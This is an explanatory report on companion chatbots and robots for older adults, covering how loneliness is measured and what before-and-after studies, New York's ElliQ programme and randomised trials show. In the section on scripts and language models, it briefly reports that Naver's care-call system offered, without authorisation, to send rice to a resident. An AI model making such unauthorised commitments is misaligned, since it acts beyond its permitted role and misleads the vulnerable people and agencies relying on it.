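# Companion chatbots for older adults: loneliness, family contact and long-term effects

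## What companion chatbots for older people are, and how loneliness is measured

A companion chatbot is a system that talks with a person to keep them company, whether by text, over the phone, through a loudspeaker or through a robot. Companies and public agencies offer these chatbots to older people because so many spend their days alone. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026), a review of 17 studies, reports that in many countries more than 20% of older people live alone, and that about one in four older people worldwide is socially isolated. Britain and Japan have appointed ministers for loneliness. South Korean municipalities hand out talking dolls, and agencies in several American states lend robots.

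These products differ in who or what produces the words, who starts the conversation and who pays, which limits how far a result from one product applies to another.

### The main forms

The simplest companion chatbots need only a telephone. Naver Cloud, part of a South Korean internet company, runs an automated check-in service called CLOVA CareCall, nicknamed Talking Buddy. It began during the pandemic as a program with a single scripted question, whether the person had a fever. Welfare officials who could not keep up with their own care calls then asked for a version that could hold a conversation, according to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026). For this, Naver used a large language model (LLM), software that is trained on large amounts of text and can converse freely. The system calls people and talks with them for two to five minutes. Cities and counties adopt the service.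 Social workers encourage people who live alone to enrol, and they monitor the conversations. When one person mentioned pain from a fractured rib, a red alert appeared on the social worker's screen.

These calls leave less room for companionship than the word "conversation" suggests. A second Korean service, now in a randomised trial, uses preset prompts. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), each call contains one to three questions drawn at random from eight topics, including meals, sleep and mood. The person may change the subject, but the prompts direct the model back towards health. Madrid and a Finnish company are trying similar calls.

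With smart speakers, by contrast, the user has to speak first. The usual example is the Amazon Echo, a loudspeaker that answers through Amazon's software assistant, Alexa. According to *Navigating the future of artificial intelligence technologies*, people use it to play music, set reminders or make video calls, and older users often ask it about their health, though they struggle to remember the commands and the speaker mishears them. Households usually buy the speaker as an ordinary appliance, and any companionship is a side effect. Even so, the Echo appeared in more of the studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed than any other device.

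ElliQ is a table-top robot made mainly for companionship by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It looks like a small lamp, with a head that swivels and lights up when it talks. A camera and a microphone monitor the room, and an algorithm uses the user's habits and past reactions to choose when to start a conversation, which it does several times a day. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, a paper written partly by company staff, that these unprompted conversations surprised or annoyed some users. The robot's software now uses generative AI to compose replies. Private customers pay $60 a month and a $250 enrolment fee, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, but agencies for ageing in states such as New York and Florida provide the robot free.

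Hyodol is a soft doll with the persona of a grandchild. Part of its speech comes from ChatGPT and part from scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, based on interviews with older Koreans. In one of her earliest scripts, the doll tells a user who comes home, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day". The doll asks unprompted for a pat on the head or to have its hand held, and the user can start a free chat at any time. Kim made the character needy because she thinks people who have spent their lives providing for a family feel empty once nobody needs them. Individuals own some of the dolls, governments rent out others and nursing homes keep some too. The company counts about 14,500 in use, according to The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). Hyodol also monitors its users, passing data on mood, meals and medication to guardians and welfare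 centres, as Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*.

The newest form is the general-purpose LLM chat app. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, asked people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou which apps they used for company, listing Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi as answers. Nobody distributes these apps to older people as a care service. The user, sometimes with another person's help, opens the app and types or speaks first, and the model generates the entire reply. These apps are companions because of how people use them, so Chen and colleagues counted anyone who had used one in the past three months for company, to share daily experiences, to express feelings or to seek reassurance.

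### Scripts, human operators and language models

It is hard to tell from a device's appearance what produces its speech. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, placed a small Japanese robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks in the homes of people who lived alone in and around Tokyo. When a participant spoke to the robot, a voice message went to a trained human operator, who wrote an empathetic answer for the robot to speak aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock. The robot also delivered preprogrammed quizzes and reminders, and relatives could type messages on a smartphone for it to read out. It used the same synthetic voice for the operators' answers, the preprogrammed content and the relatives' messages.

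In an operator-mediated companion, a person reads the user's messages and decides how to reply. An autonomous companion's replies come from software, which may follow a script or run on an LLM. The distinction matters when someone uses an older result to argue for or against a 2026 product, because results from the two kinds of system mislead in different ways. If an operator-mediated robot relieves loneliness, part of the credit may belong to the operator. That result is fair evidence for a service in which paid listeners work through a robot, but weaker evidence for an autonomous robot.

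Results from scripted systems may understate both the benefits and the risks of chatbots that generate their own replies. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) tested a version of the Hyodol doll with ChatGPT-3.5 because users of the older, rule-based version commonly complained that it could not sustain a natural exchange. People who tire of a stilted doll gain little from it, but they are also unlikely to spend hours a day with it or grow attached to it. Generated replies can also contain errors that a script would prevent. Naver's system once offered, without authorisation, to send bags of rice to a resident who was short of money.

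Most of the evidence comes from the older systems. Satake and colleagues searched for studies of autonomous companions published up to November 2024, and only one of the 17 they included used an LLM. The same product name can also refer to different systems. Intuition Robotics updates ElliQ's software every three to four weeks, and "Hyodol" has meant both a rule-based doll and one connected to ChatGPT. Findings about either product therefore need to be reported with their date and the type of system.

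### Loneliness, social isolation and family contact

Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the relationships they have and those they want. Social isolation means having few ties or little contact with other people, whether or not the person minds. Family contact is how often a person is in touch with relatives and how good that contact is.

Loneliness and social isolation do not always occur together, as two invented cases show. A widow of 80 has daughters who ring every evening and friends who take her to lunch, so she is not isolated, but she is lonely because nobody has replaced the husband she used to talk everything over with. A retired man of the same age who sees a brother twice a year and nods to a neighbour is isolated, but he likes it that way and is not lonely. A companion chatbot could in principle ease the widow's loneliness, but it could not make the man less isolated,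 because a chatbot does not count as a social tie.

Loneliness and social isolation also carry different risks. A 2025 meta-analysis of 86 long-running studies of older people, summarised in ICT&Health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026), linked loneliness with a 14% higher risk of death and social isolation with a 35% higher risk. Researchers nonetheless conflate the two. Lee and colleagues name social isolation as their main outcome but measure it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which a man who is isolated but content would score as well connected.

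### The questionnaires

The UCLA Loneliness Scale, named after the University of California, Los Angeles, is the standard measure of loneliness. The full version has 20 items, such as "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?", and respondents answer each from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Nine items describe the opposite of loneliness, so researchers reverse the scores for those items before adding them all up (*An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales*). Totals range from 20 to 80, and higher totals mean greater loneliness.

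Large surveys use a three-item version, which asks about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated from others. Chen and colleagues offered three answers to each item (hardly ever, some of the time, often), so scores run from 3 to 9. Murayama and Takase screened their participants with a four-answer form that runs from 3 to 12. Both teams used 6 as a threshold, but a 6 indicates milder loneliness on the four-answer form, because someone can reach it by choosing the second-lowest answer to every item, whereas on the three-answer form they would reach it by answering "some of the time" throughout.

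The Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) measures social ties. It has three items about family and three about friends, covering how many the respondent has contact with, can discuss private matters with and can call on for help. One item is the number of relatives the respondent sees or hears from at least once a month, scored from 0 for none to 5 for nine or more. The total runs from 0 to 30, and higher scores are better, unlike on the UCLA scale. Researchers commonly treat a score below 12 as a sign of a limited network. Chen and colleagues excluded AI systems from the count.

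The LSNS-6 counts people, so it can miss changes in how often family members are in touch. If a daughter who used to ring every day now rings once a month, her mother's score on the item that counts relatives stays the same. Murayama and Takase instead asked participants how often they met and how often they phoned relatives who lived elsewhere, with answers from "never" to almost every day, and converted the replies into contacts per month. Answers to questions like these can show the drop in the daughter's calls.

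### How common loneliness and companion use are

Estimates of loneliness vary with the population and the question. Lee and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate of about 16% for people of all ages worldwide. ICT&Health reports that a 2024 meta-analysis of 70 studies and more than 462,000 people found a rate of around 23% among older Europeans. *Efficacy of human–robot interaction on local residents* (Kuroishi, Kikuchi and Kazawa, 2025) cites about 40% for local residents in Japan. Part of this spread probably comes from how loneliness is measured, given the loose thresholds described above.

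Figures on companion use are scarcer. Of the 427 people whom Chen and colleagues surveyed between March and May 2026, 168 (39.3%) had used conversational AI for company in the previous three months. This share is a poor guide to Guangzhou as a whole because the team recruited volunteers through six community health centres and defined companionship broadly. Counts of services suggest a much smaller group. Naver's check-in calls reached 30,000 users in 128 South Korean cities, counties and districts in August 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*. Together with the 14,500 Hyodol dolls, that is well under 1% of the roughly ten million South Koreans over 65.

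The services also reach people they are not meant for. Naver describes its calls as a service for people who live alone, but *Who is left behind?* reports that only 36% of the 2,990 residents who agreed to take part in a pilot in Jeongeup, a rural area, lived alone. The residents' mean age was 77.9. An average result from such a group combines people who lack conversation with people who live with a spouse.

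### Comparing results across scales

A two-point drop is a bigger change on a scale from 3 to 9 than on one from 20 to 80. Researchers therefore divide a difference by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores, to get a standardised effect. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Murayama and Takase planned their trial around a difference of 7 points on the 20-item scale, as found in an earlier trial of Paro, a robotic seal. With a standard deviation of 10, that is an effect of 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7, and a difference of 3 points would be 0.3. In the Guangzhou survey, the standard deviation on the three-item scale was 1.67, so an effect of 0.3 would be half a point.

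An effect size depends on the figures used to calculate it. Jung and colleagues reported 0.29 for Hyodol users, whose mean score fell from 44.0 to 41.3 over about six months. Because this compares the same people before and after, with no control group, it is not equivalent to a 0.29 from a randomised trial.

Satake and colleagues also used before-and-after changes, and they divided them by the standard deviation of the changes. If scores have a standard deviation σ at both times and the two sets of scores correlate at *r*, the changes have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − *r*)). None of the studies reported *r*, so the reviewers assumed 0.5, which makes the standard deviation of the changes equal to σ. If the true correlation were 0.7, a 3-point drop with σ = 10 would give an effect size of 0.39 instead of 0.30, even though the drop in loneliness is the same.

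### Supplement or displacement

Studies of companions test two rival expectations. The first is that a companion is a supplement, which supplies conversation missing from a person's day and may lead them back to other people. Broadbent and colleagues describe how a robot can give people in the same room something to talk about, or host a video call with relatives. Naver's calls encourage people to socialise more. Chen and colleagues predict that an extra conversation partner would help people with few confidants a good deal and people with many only a little. Surveys should therefore find the largest difference between users and non-users among people with low LSNS-6 scores.

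The rival expectation is displacement, in which the companion takes time or emotional effort that would otherwise have gone to people. The older person might ring a friend less often because the need to talk has passed, or come to find people harder work than a machine. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old Hyodol user in Yongin, told the news agency AFP that she prefers the doll to people because it never hurts her. Her case does not establish displacement, since she has limited contact with her daughter, who lives far away and has health problems of her own. Displacement could also begin with the family. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended the doll to Bang, worries that relatives may visit less if they feel that a device is looking after their parent, but she gave no example of this happening.

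A loneliness score alone cannot show whether the supplement view or the displacement view is right. A woman who swaps a strained weekly call with her son for a cheerful daily chat with a doll might become less lonely, as the supplement view predicts, but also have less family contact, as the displacement view predicts. If a robot's prompts instead lead her to call her son more often and the calls go badly, contact rises but her loneliness may not change. Each view could also be right for different people, which an average would hide. Researchers need to measure contact as well as loneliness, and preferably to ask the relatives too. Of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed, 12 measured loneliness and none used a validated scale of social isolation.

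## Before-and-after studies and public programmes

In most studies of companions for older people, participants fill in a loneliness questionnaire, live with the companion for a few weeks and then fill in the questionnaire again. Satake and colleagues planned a stricter review that would compare people who had a companion with people who did not. They found too few studies with usable control groups, so they measured the change within the groups that had a companion. Their result, published in January 2026, is a good summary of how loneliness scores change while older people use companions, but much weaker evidence that the companions cause the change.

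### The pooled result

The reviewers screened 1,445 records and kept 17 studies. Most were small, with a median of 18 people in the group using a companion, although the largest group had 291. Participants were 78 years old on average, and most were women. Nine studies tested robots, and the other eight tested voice assistants, chatbots or animated characters on a screen. The shortest study consisted of three brief sessions, and the longest lasted four months.

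The reviewers pooled the loneliness results of the ten studies that reported enough data. The standardised mean change was an improvement of 0.350, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.180 to 0.520. This is the average fall in loneliness divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which equals the standard deviation of the scores because the reviewers assumed a correlation of 0.5 between scores before and after. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, the average fall is therefore 3.5 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.2. On the 20-item UCLA scale, a fall of 3.5 points is equivalent to moving one step on three or four questions, for instance from "sometimes" to "rarely" lacking companionship.

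Many participants' scores still rise when the average falls by that much. If the individual changes follow a bell curve, a standardised mean change of 0.35 means that about 64% of participants score lower at the end and 36% score higher. With no average change, the split would be 50–50.

The reviewers repeated the analysis with correlations of 0.3 and 0.7 and described the result as stable. That is fair for the direction of the effect, but less so for its size. For a study that reports only the standard deviations before and after, an effect size of 0.35 becomes about 0.30 at the lower correlation and 0.45 at the higher one.

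Results for individual studies ranged from 0.02 to 0.96, and none showed loneliness getting worse. A small study cannot measure an effect of this size precisely. In a group of 18 people whose changes have a standard deviation of 10, a 3.5-point fall has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Later results have been less consistent. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes research that sorted users of the Hyodol doll into three groups by pattern of engagement. Loneliness fell in some of the groups, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

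Robots appeared to do better than other companions, with a pooled change of 0.479 in four studies against 0.274 in six. But the interval for robots, 0.023 to 0.935, contains the whole interval for the other companions. The reviewers treat the difference as a hypothesis for future research. They also pooled nine studies of depression and found an improvement of 0.464, which averaged 1.3 points in the studies that used a common 15-item depression questionnaire. The reviewers call that modest because one person's score has to change by about 1.95 points before a clinician can be even 67% confident that the change is more than measurement error.

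The underlying studies were mostly weak. On a nine-star checklist of study quality, the reviewers rated one study high, ten moderate and six low. No study used blinded outcome assessment, in which the person collecting the answers does not know who received the companion. A few papers reported scores outside the questionnaire's possible range, which points to mistakes in scoring or reporting.

The one LLM study among the 17, by Wang and Li, did not report the group averages needed for the calculation, so the pooled figure of 0.350 includes no LLM companion. People who cite that figure to support a 2026 product are relying on results from older smart speakers, scripted robots and similar systems.

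### Why scores fall without a companion

Loneliness scores can fall between two questionnaires without any intervention. One cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of people chosen for extreme scores to score closer to average the next time.

Suppose that older people in a district average 35 on the UCLA loneliness scale, and an agency offers companions to a lonelier group that averages 45. Each person's score is partly lasting and partly due to passing events, such as a bad night or a cancelled visit. Because the agency chose people with high scores, more of them were having a bad week than a good one. As the bad weeks pass, the group's average falls. The size of the fall depends on the retest correlation, which measures how closely people's second scores follow their first. With a correlation of 0.7, the group keeps 70% of its distance from the district average, so its expected second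 score is 35 + 0.7 × (45 − 35) = 42, a fall of 3 points with no treatment.

In Satake and colleagues' units, a fall of 3 points is 0.30, which is most of their pooled effect. If the correlation were 0.5, as they assumed, the expected fall would be 5 points, which is more than the whole effect.

The pooled improvement could still be real. Regression to the mean depends on how a study recruits people. Ten of the 17 studies recruited people because they lived alone, which is a lasting circumstance, and such a group should regress less than one chosen for high loneliness scores. Some regression is still likely, because people tend to volunteer, or be put forward by relatives, when things are going badly. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell how much of a fall comes from regression. The companion could have caused the whole 2.7-point fall among the Hyodol users whom Jung and colleagues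 followed, or the same fall could have happened without it.

Attention from staff is another possible cause of improvement. Someone usually installs the companion and explains it, and a researcher visits with questionnaires. Broadbent and colleagues write that programmes using ElliQ, the table-top robot, need telephone support and technicians who can make home visits. For a person who sees few others, those visits are company, and a before-and-after study counts their effect as part of the robot's.

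The results of a before-and-after study can also reflect changes unrelated to the chatbot, such as the arrival of spring, the end of a pandemic lockdown or the easing of grief. *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023) describes Dorothy Elicati, an 84-year-old New Yorker who had lived with the robot ElliQ for four months. Her husband had died the previous November. Elicati said she had become very depressed and wondered whether she could have got through those months without the robot. It may have helped her, but a questionnaire given before and after those four months could not separate its effect from the passage of time.

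Participants who received a free device from a friendly researcher may also give the answers they think the researcher wants. Those who dislike the device may return it and never fill in the second questionnaire, leaving mostly satisfied users in the average. Satake and colleagues found that studies reported dropouts inconsistently, so it is hard to say how often this happened.

Other influences push loneliness scores up. Older people lose friends, hearing and mobility, so a companion that kept loneliness steady for two years might be helping considerably. These losses are probably small over a few weeks, but a one-group study lasting years could understate a real benefit because of them. A control group recruited in the same way would go through the same seasons, losses and regression to the mean, which is why controlled trials provide stronger evidence.

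### A five-week pilot in Sydney

A recent Australian pilot has the same design on a smaller scale. Suraj Samtani, a clinical psychologist at the University of New South Wales, tested AI companions with twelve residents of Leigh Place, a care home in south-west Sydney. His team designed the characters together with people who have dementia. Over five weeks, the residents' self-reported loneliness fell by 16%.

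Samtani describes one resident with dementia, whom he calls Rose, who often talked about her traumatic childhood and the loss of her mother. A character called Viv listened however often she repeated the story, and some of their conversations lasted two hours. Staff in residential care typically have about 30 minutes a day for each resident. Other residents struggled because of poor hearing, language barriers or hitches in the conversation, and several said clearly that they preferred talking to people.

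The 16% fall is hard to interpret without knowing which questionnaire the study used. On the 20-item UCLA scale, a 16% fall from a score of 45 is about 7 points, which would be a large change. On the three-item version, a 16% fall from 6 is about one point, or one answer changed by one step. With twelve people, even the 7-point fall would be uncertain. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 point to about 14. Samtani describes no control group. He calls the study a small pilot and "not a definitive trial", and he wants a larger randomised trial with more languages and subtitles for people who are hard of hearing.

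### New York's "95% reduction in loneliness"

The most widely repeated figure about companions for older people, a reported 95% reduction in loneliness, comes from a public programme in New York State. In May 2022 the state's Office for the Aging announced that it would give more than 800 ElliQ robots to residents for free. According to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors*, the two-year rollout cost $1.4 million, which is roughly $1,700 a robot. The agency announced the 95% figure in August 2023.

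Taken literally, the phrase means that loneliness scores fell by 95%. A UCLA score cannot fall that far, because the lowest possible score is 20. Even a fall from 45 to 20 is only 56%. The phrase could also mean that 95% of users scored lower than before they got the robot. If changes follow a bell curve, this would require a standardised mean change of about 1.6, well above the 0.96 in the most favourable study that Satake and colleagues pooled. The remaining possibility is that 95% of the people who answered a question said that the robot had made them less lonely.

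Greg Olsen, then the agency's acting director, told Fry that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. WAMC, a public radio station, reported him as saying that the programme produced a 95% reduction. *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024), published by the robot's maker, Intuition Robotics, explains the 95% by saying that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six times a week. This doesn't settle which version is correct, because it measures use, and people can use a robot often and still be lonely.

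### The survey behind the number

The evidence is based on a short questionnaire, the Companion Robot Impact Scale (CoBot-I). Researchers at the universities of Auckland, Duke and Cornell proposed it in July 2023, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Companion Robots*. Three of those researchers also wrote the paper on ElliQ with company staff. The seven-item version covers loneliness, health, mental activity, mood and quality of life. Broadbent and colleagues chose it because they thought the alternatives were too complex and difficult for users to complete.

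Researchers using the UCLA scale detect change by asking its questions twice, and none of the questions mention a device. With CoBot-I, people rate once what the robot has done for them. Because there is no earlier score, regression to the mean cannot distort the answers, but researchers also cannot check the answers against how lonely the person was before. Respondents have to estimate how lonely they would be without the robot, which is what a study is supposed to find out.

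The setting also encourages favourable answers. ElliQ presents the survey itself, after at least 30 days in the person's home, and many people would hesitate to tell it that it had not helped. The loneliness item is about how users feel when the robot is with them, so someone who enjoys its company but is lonely at night could truthfully agree with the item.

Andruszkiewicz (2023) reports a survey of ElliQ users in *The Results Are In*, a post on its maker's blog. ElliQ presented the survey to 278 users who had had the robot for at least 30 days, and 173 of them (62%) completed it. Andruszkiewicz writes that the robot reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents and improved general wellness for 97.6%.

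The company's 95.9% and the state's 95% come from different but overlapping samples. The company's figure comes from 173 people in programmes across the United States and Canada. Broadbent and colleagues trace the state's figure to 107 older New Yorkers, some of whom were among the 173 and others of whom joined later. Both groups had had the robot for at least 30 days. The shared threshold and the overlap make it likely that the 95% also came from CoBot-I, but Broadbent and colleagues do not name the question that produced it. If it is a share of people, it represents about 102 of the 107.

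Broadbent and colleagues report that 80% of the 173 agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, while the company's blog gives 96% for what appears to be the same survey. The blog may have also counted a milder answer. On the quality-of-life question, 74% said that their life was better or very much better since they got the robot, and including those who answered "somewhat better" raises the share to 90%.

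Nonresponse could also have inflated these results. People who completed the survey had used their robots on more days than those who did not. If none of the 105 people who failed to complete it felt any less lonely, the 95.9% would fall to about 60% of everyone invited, and the 80% to about 50%. Those are worst cases, and some of the nonrespondents surely liked the robot. Anyone who returned the robot within 30 days would not have been in the sample.

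The published paper on the survey describes no control group, although a press article, *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024), reported that the survey had randomised controls. Andruszkiewicz mentions "a randomized group of users", but everyone invited already had a robot, so this can mean at most that the company picked at random whom to invite. Elizabeth Broadbent, the paper's first author, told Demaitre that the company had mainly run the study. She wanted a randomised trial next, with half the participants getting ElliQ and half getting something else.

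### The case for the programme

The survey indicates that most people who kept the robot and answered the questions liked it and felt that it helped. A public agency can reasonably care about that, and New York's argument for the programme is not based on the 95% figure alone.

Olsen's main point is that there are too few people to do the job. He told Fry that he cannot make a visitor appear at someone's door, and that the robots add to human help and do not replace it. The agency's average client is a low-income woman of 83 with four to ten chronic conditions. Care workers in the United States earned a median of $15.43 an hour at the time, and turnover was high. The agency already ran friendly-visitor programmes and telephone trees and gave out animatronic pets, but Olsen considered ElliQ uniquely effective. He was comparing it with what lonely clients would otherwise get, which for many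 was very little.

Usage data support the programme more firmly than the survey does, because the counts do not depend on users' wish to please. New York's users interacted with ElliQ an average of 33.6 times a day according to Fry and 37 times according to WAMC, which reports that over half of the interactions were purely for companionship. These figures show that people used the robots, although the robot itself starts some of the interactions.

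Before placing a robot, staff in Dutchess County ask two questions from the UCLA scale about how often the person feels that no one really knows them well and how often they feel no longer close to anyone. If New York had asked these questions again six months later, both of people who had received a robot and of people still waiting for one, it could have compared loneliness in the two groups. The satisfaction survey does not allow this comparison.

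Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at the Feinstein Institutes on Long Island, questioned the screening for another reason. She told WAMC that a non-human companion might harm the social life of an extremely lonely person, because such people are already less inclined to talk to others. Dor Skuler, the company's co-founder, agreed that ElliQ does not suit everyone. He said he would rather place fewer robots than put them in the wrong homes, and added that the agency decides who gets one.

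### The programme in 2026

New York was still giving out the robots in 2026. Local agencies for ageing distribute them free to people who have electricity and stable Wi-Fi, and the robot speaks only English, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026). The article reports that roughly 750 of about 900 robots had been placed, an undated count it credits to the Associated Press. In September 2023, just over 300 of a planned 834 had been placed.

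*Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Assaf Gad, the company's chief strategy officer, named the New York agency among the programmes that provide ElliQ free. The article also describes Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, who has had his robot for about four years, far longer than any study that Satake and colleagues reviewed lasted. He plays games on it, joins online bingo and sometimes tells it to leave him alone for a while. He said it is like having somebody living with him.

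The 95% figure is also still being repeated. In February, Small (2026) wrote in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* that ElliQ was "reducing loneliness by 95%" among thousands of older people, extending a result from 107 New Yorkers to every user. UTMB (2026), a medical university in Texas, began recruiting older adults in the autumn to try ElliQ at home, including its reminders and wellness check-ins.

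## Randomised trials with older people

In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random who gets a companion and who does not. The two groups differ at the start only by luck, so if one group is clearly less lonely at the end, the companion is the likely reason. Few researchers have run such trials with older people, and most of those trials are small.

Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, searched five databases for randomised trials published up to November 2025. They found eight, with 611 participants in total and between 24 and 142 in each. The programmes lasted 2 to 12 weeks. Some of the systems would not count as companion chatbots. One was a computer program for cognitive training, and three trials used Paro, a robotic seal that reacts to people but does not speak.

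### A small effect on depression

In the seven trials that measured depression, people who used the systems ended up slightly less depressed than people in the comparison groups. The pooled effect was −0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.48 to −0.02), measured as Hedges' *g*, a standardised effect corrected for small samples. Results were consistent across the trials, with 10.7% of the variation between them not explained by chance (I²).

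Companionship may have had little to do with this benefit. When Gou and colleagues split the trials by purpose, the effect was −0.40 (interval −0.62 to −0.19) for cognitive training systems and −0.07 (−0.47 to 0.33) for companionship systems. The two largest trials both tested training, one with a Korean robot in hour-long sessions twice a week and the other with the Spanish computer program. The interval for companionship includes a modest benefit, but the training results are not evidence that products made for conversation help.

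### Loneliness: three trials and a very wide interval

Only three trials measured loneliness, with 95 people in each group. The pooled effect was −0.67 standard deviations, larger than the effect on depression, but its interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23. If the standard deviation on the 20-item UCLA scale is 10 points, the companion group would score 6.7 points lower on average, with an interval from about 26 points lower to 12 points higher.

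The interval is this wide because the three trials disagree (I² was 89%) and because there are only three of them. Gou and colleagues used the Hartung–Knapp method, which first takes a weighted average of the results. It then estimates the standard error, the typical error of that average, from how far the individual results lie from it. Finally, it multiplies the standard error by a number that depends on how many trials there are:

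interval = average ± multiplier × standard error

For large samples the multiplier is 1.96, which assumes that the standard error is known almost exactly. Here the standard error has to be estimated from three results, which can easily fall close together by luck and make it look too small. The multiplier is therefore larger, at 4.30. This value is for two degrees of freedom, because once the average is fixed, only two of the three distances from it can vary freely. With seven trials, as for depression, the multiplier is 2.45.

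The published interval extends 1.90 on either side of the average, so the standard error must be 1.90 ÷ 4.30 = 0.442. A multiplier of 1.96 would have given an interval from about −1.54 to 0.20, which is less than half as wide but still includes zero. The choice of method therefore explains the extreme width, but the trials disagree enough that the result would be uncertain even with the narrower interval.

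Gou and colleagues also removed each trial in turn and found that the result never became statistically significant, which they took as a sign of robustness. This is weak evidence because two trials leave only one degree of freedom, which raises the multiplier to 12.7. Almost no pair of small trials could produce a significant result with a multiplier that large.

Gou and colleagues explain the finding by suggesting that loneliness in old age comes from bereavement, retirement and living alone, which a few weeks with a machine cannot change. That may be true, but the data are also compatible with a large benefit, so they do not show that companions fail. Gou and colleagues themselves rate the certainty of the loneliness evidence as low.

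### What the three trials compared

The three trials also addressed different questions. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested Pepper, a four-foot humanoid robot, in eight English care homes and one Japanese one. Pepper held conversations without a hidden operator. Residents who used it had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, in which they could talk to it, play games, listen to music or call their families. Twelve residents used a version that started with information about their culture and might, for example, bring up football with an English resident. Eleven used a version that guessed at their interests, and ten had only their usual care.

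The researchers measured loneliness with an eight-item scale (range 8 to 32). The average fell from 14.9 to 14.3 with the culturally informed robot and from 18.8 to 17.2 with the other robot, and rose from 15.7 to 16.5 without one. Chance could easily produce differences of that size in such small groups. The robot groups did significantly better on emotional wellbeing, but largely because the score of the residents without a robot fell from 82.8 to 67.6 on a 100-point scale. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some of these residents may have wanted a robot and felt low when they saw their neighbours get one. This can happen in any trial where people know what they have missed, and it makes the companion look better than it is.

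The second trial, *Effect of a Group-Based Personal Assistive RObot (PARO) Robot Intervention* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), involved 118 people with mild dementia in Taiwan. The robot group met weekly for six weeks, spending half an hour each time with Paro, a robot seal that does not converse. Participants also had each other's company during the sessions.

Marcia Shade of the University of Nebraska led the third trial, which enrolled 50 people aged 60 or over who lived alone with chronic pain. According to the university's *The Loneliness Epidemic Tailoring Interventions to Reduce Loneliness and Pain*, a registry entry that appears to describe the trial, both groups used a smart speaker for a 15-minute routine every morning and evening for 12 weeks. The standard routine was meditation, a trivia game and a joke, while the other was tailored to each person's personality and tastes. *A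 scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that loneliness fell significantly in the group with the personalised routine. Because both groups used a voice assistant, the comparison measures only the effect of personalising it and leaves out any benefit of an ordinary one.

Judging by the group sizes, Gou and colleagues appear to have compared 12 residents who had the culturally informed Pepper with 10 who had usual care, 58 people in the Paro trial with 60 others, and 25 voice-assistant users with 25 others. If so, only 22 of the 190 people were in a comparison of a talking machine with no machine.

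*Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, a broader review by Meier, Buchtova and colleagues also published in May 2026, was inconclusive too. It pooled seven randomised trials of apps, video calls, robots and similar technology with 580 people of all ages. The average effect on loneliness was −0.21, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.17. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar programme would probably lie, ran from −1.14 to 0.63, or from a large reduction in loneliness to a moderate increase.

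### The Tokyo trial

Murayama and Takase's trial, which ran in and around Tokyo from February 2023 to June 2024, is more informative about people who live at home. It is not among Gou and colleagues' eight, and it probably would not have qualified, because human operators wrote the conversational replies that the robot, BOCCO emo, spoke.

Flyers invited older people to talk with a robot every day and did not stress loneliness. Of the 76 people assessed, three scored below the loneliness threshold. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the other 73 to have the robot for four weeks and 37 to a waiting group, which received no service in those weeks and could have the robot afterwards. In each group, 34 people completed both questionnaires. These 68 people had an average age of 82.3, and 64 were women. Users exchanged an average of 5.5 messages a day with the robot, though one person averaged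 18.

On the 20-item UCLA scale, average loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group, from 41.2 to 37.4 (the figures are rounded), and by 0.6 points in the waiting group, from 39.3 to 38.9. It therefore fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group (confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Dividing 3.1 by the standard deviation at the start, about 11, gives a standardised effect of 0.28.

The waiting group's small fall helps to answer the main objection to before-and-after studies, which is regression to the mean. Some regression was likely because the researchers had selected people for being lonely, but it can't have amounted to much in this trial. Without a control group, the study would have reported an effect of 3.7 points instead of 3.1, overstating it by about a fifth.

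The effect is still smaller than the 7 points the researchers had planned for, even at the most favourable end of the interval. Psychological wellbeing improved by 1.9 points more in the robot group on a 25-point scale (interval 0.1 to 3.7). Six other outcomes, including depression and self-rated health, showed no significant difference. The loneliness result deserves more weight than the wellbeing result, because the researchers had chosen loneliness as the main outcome in advance, while wellbeing was one of seven secondary outcomes and only just reached significance.

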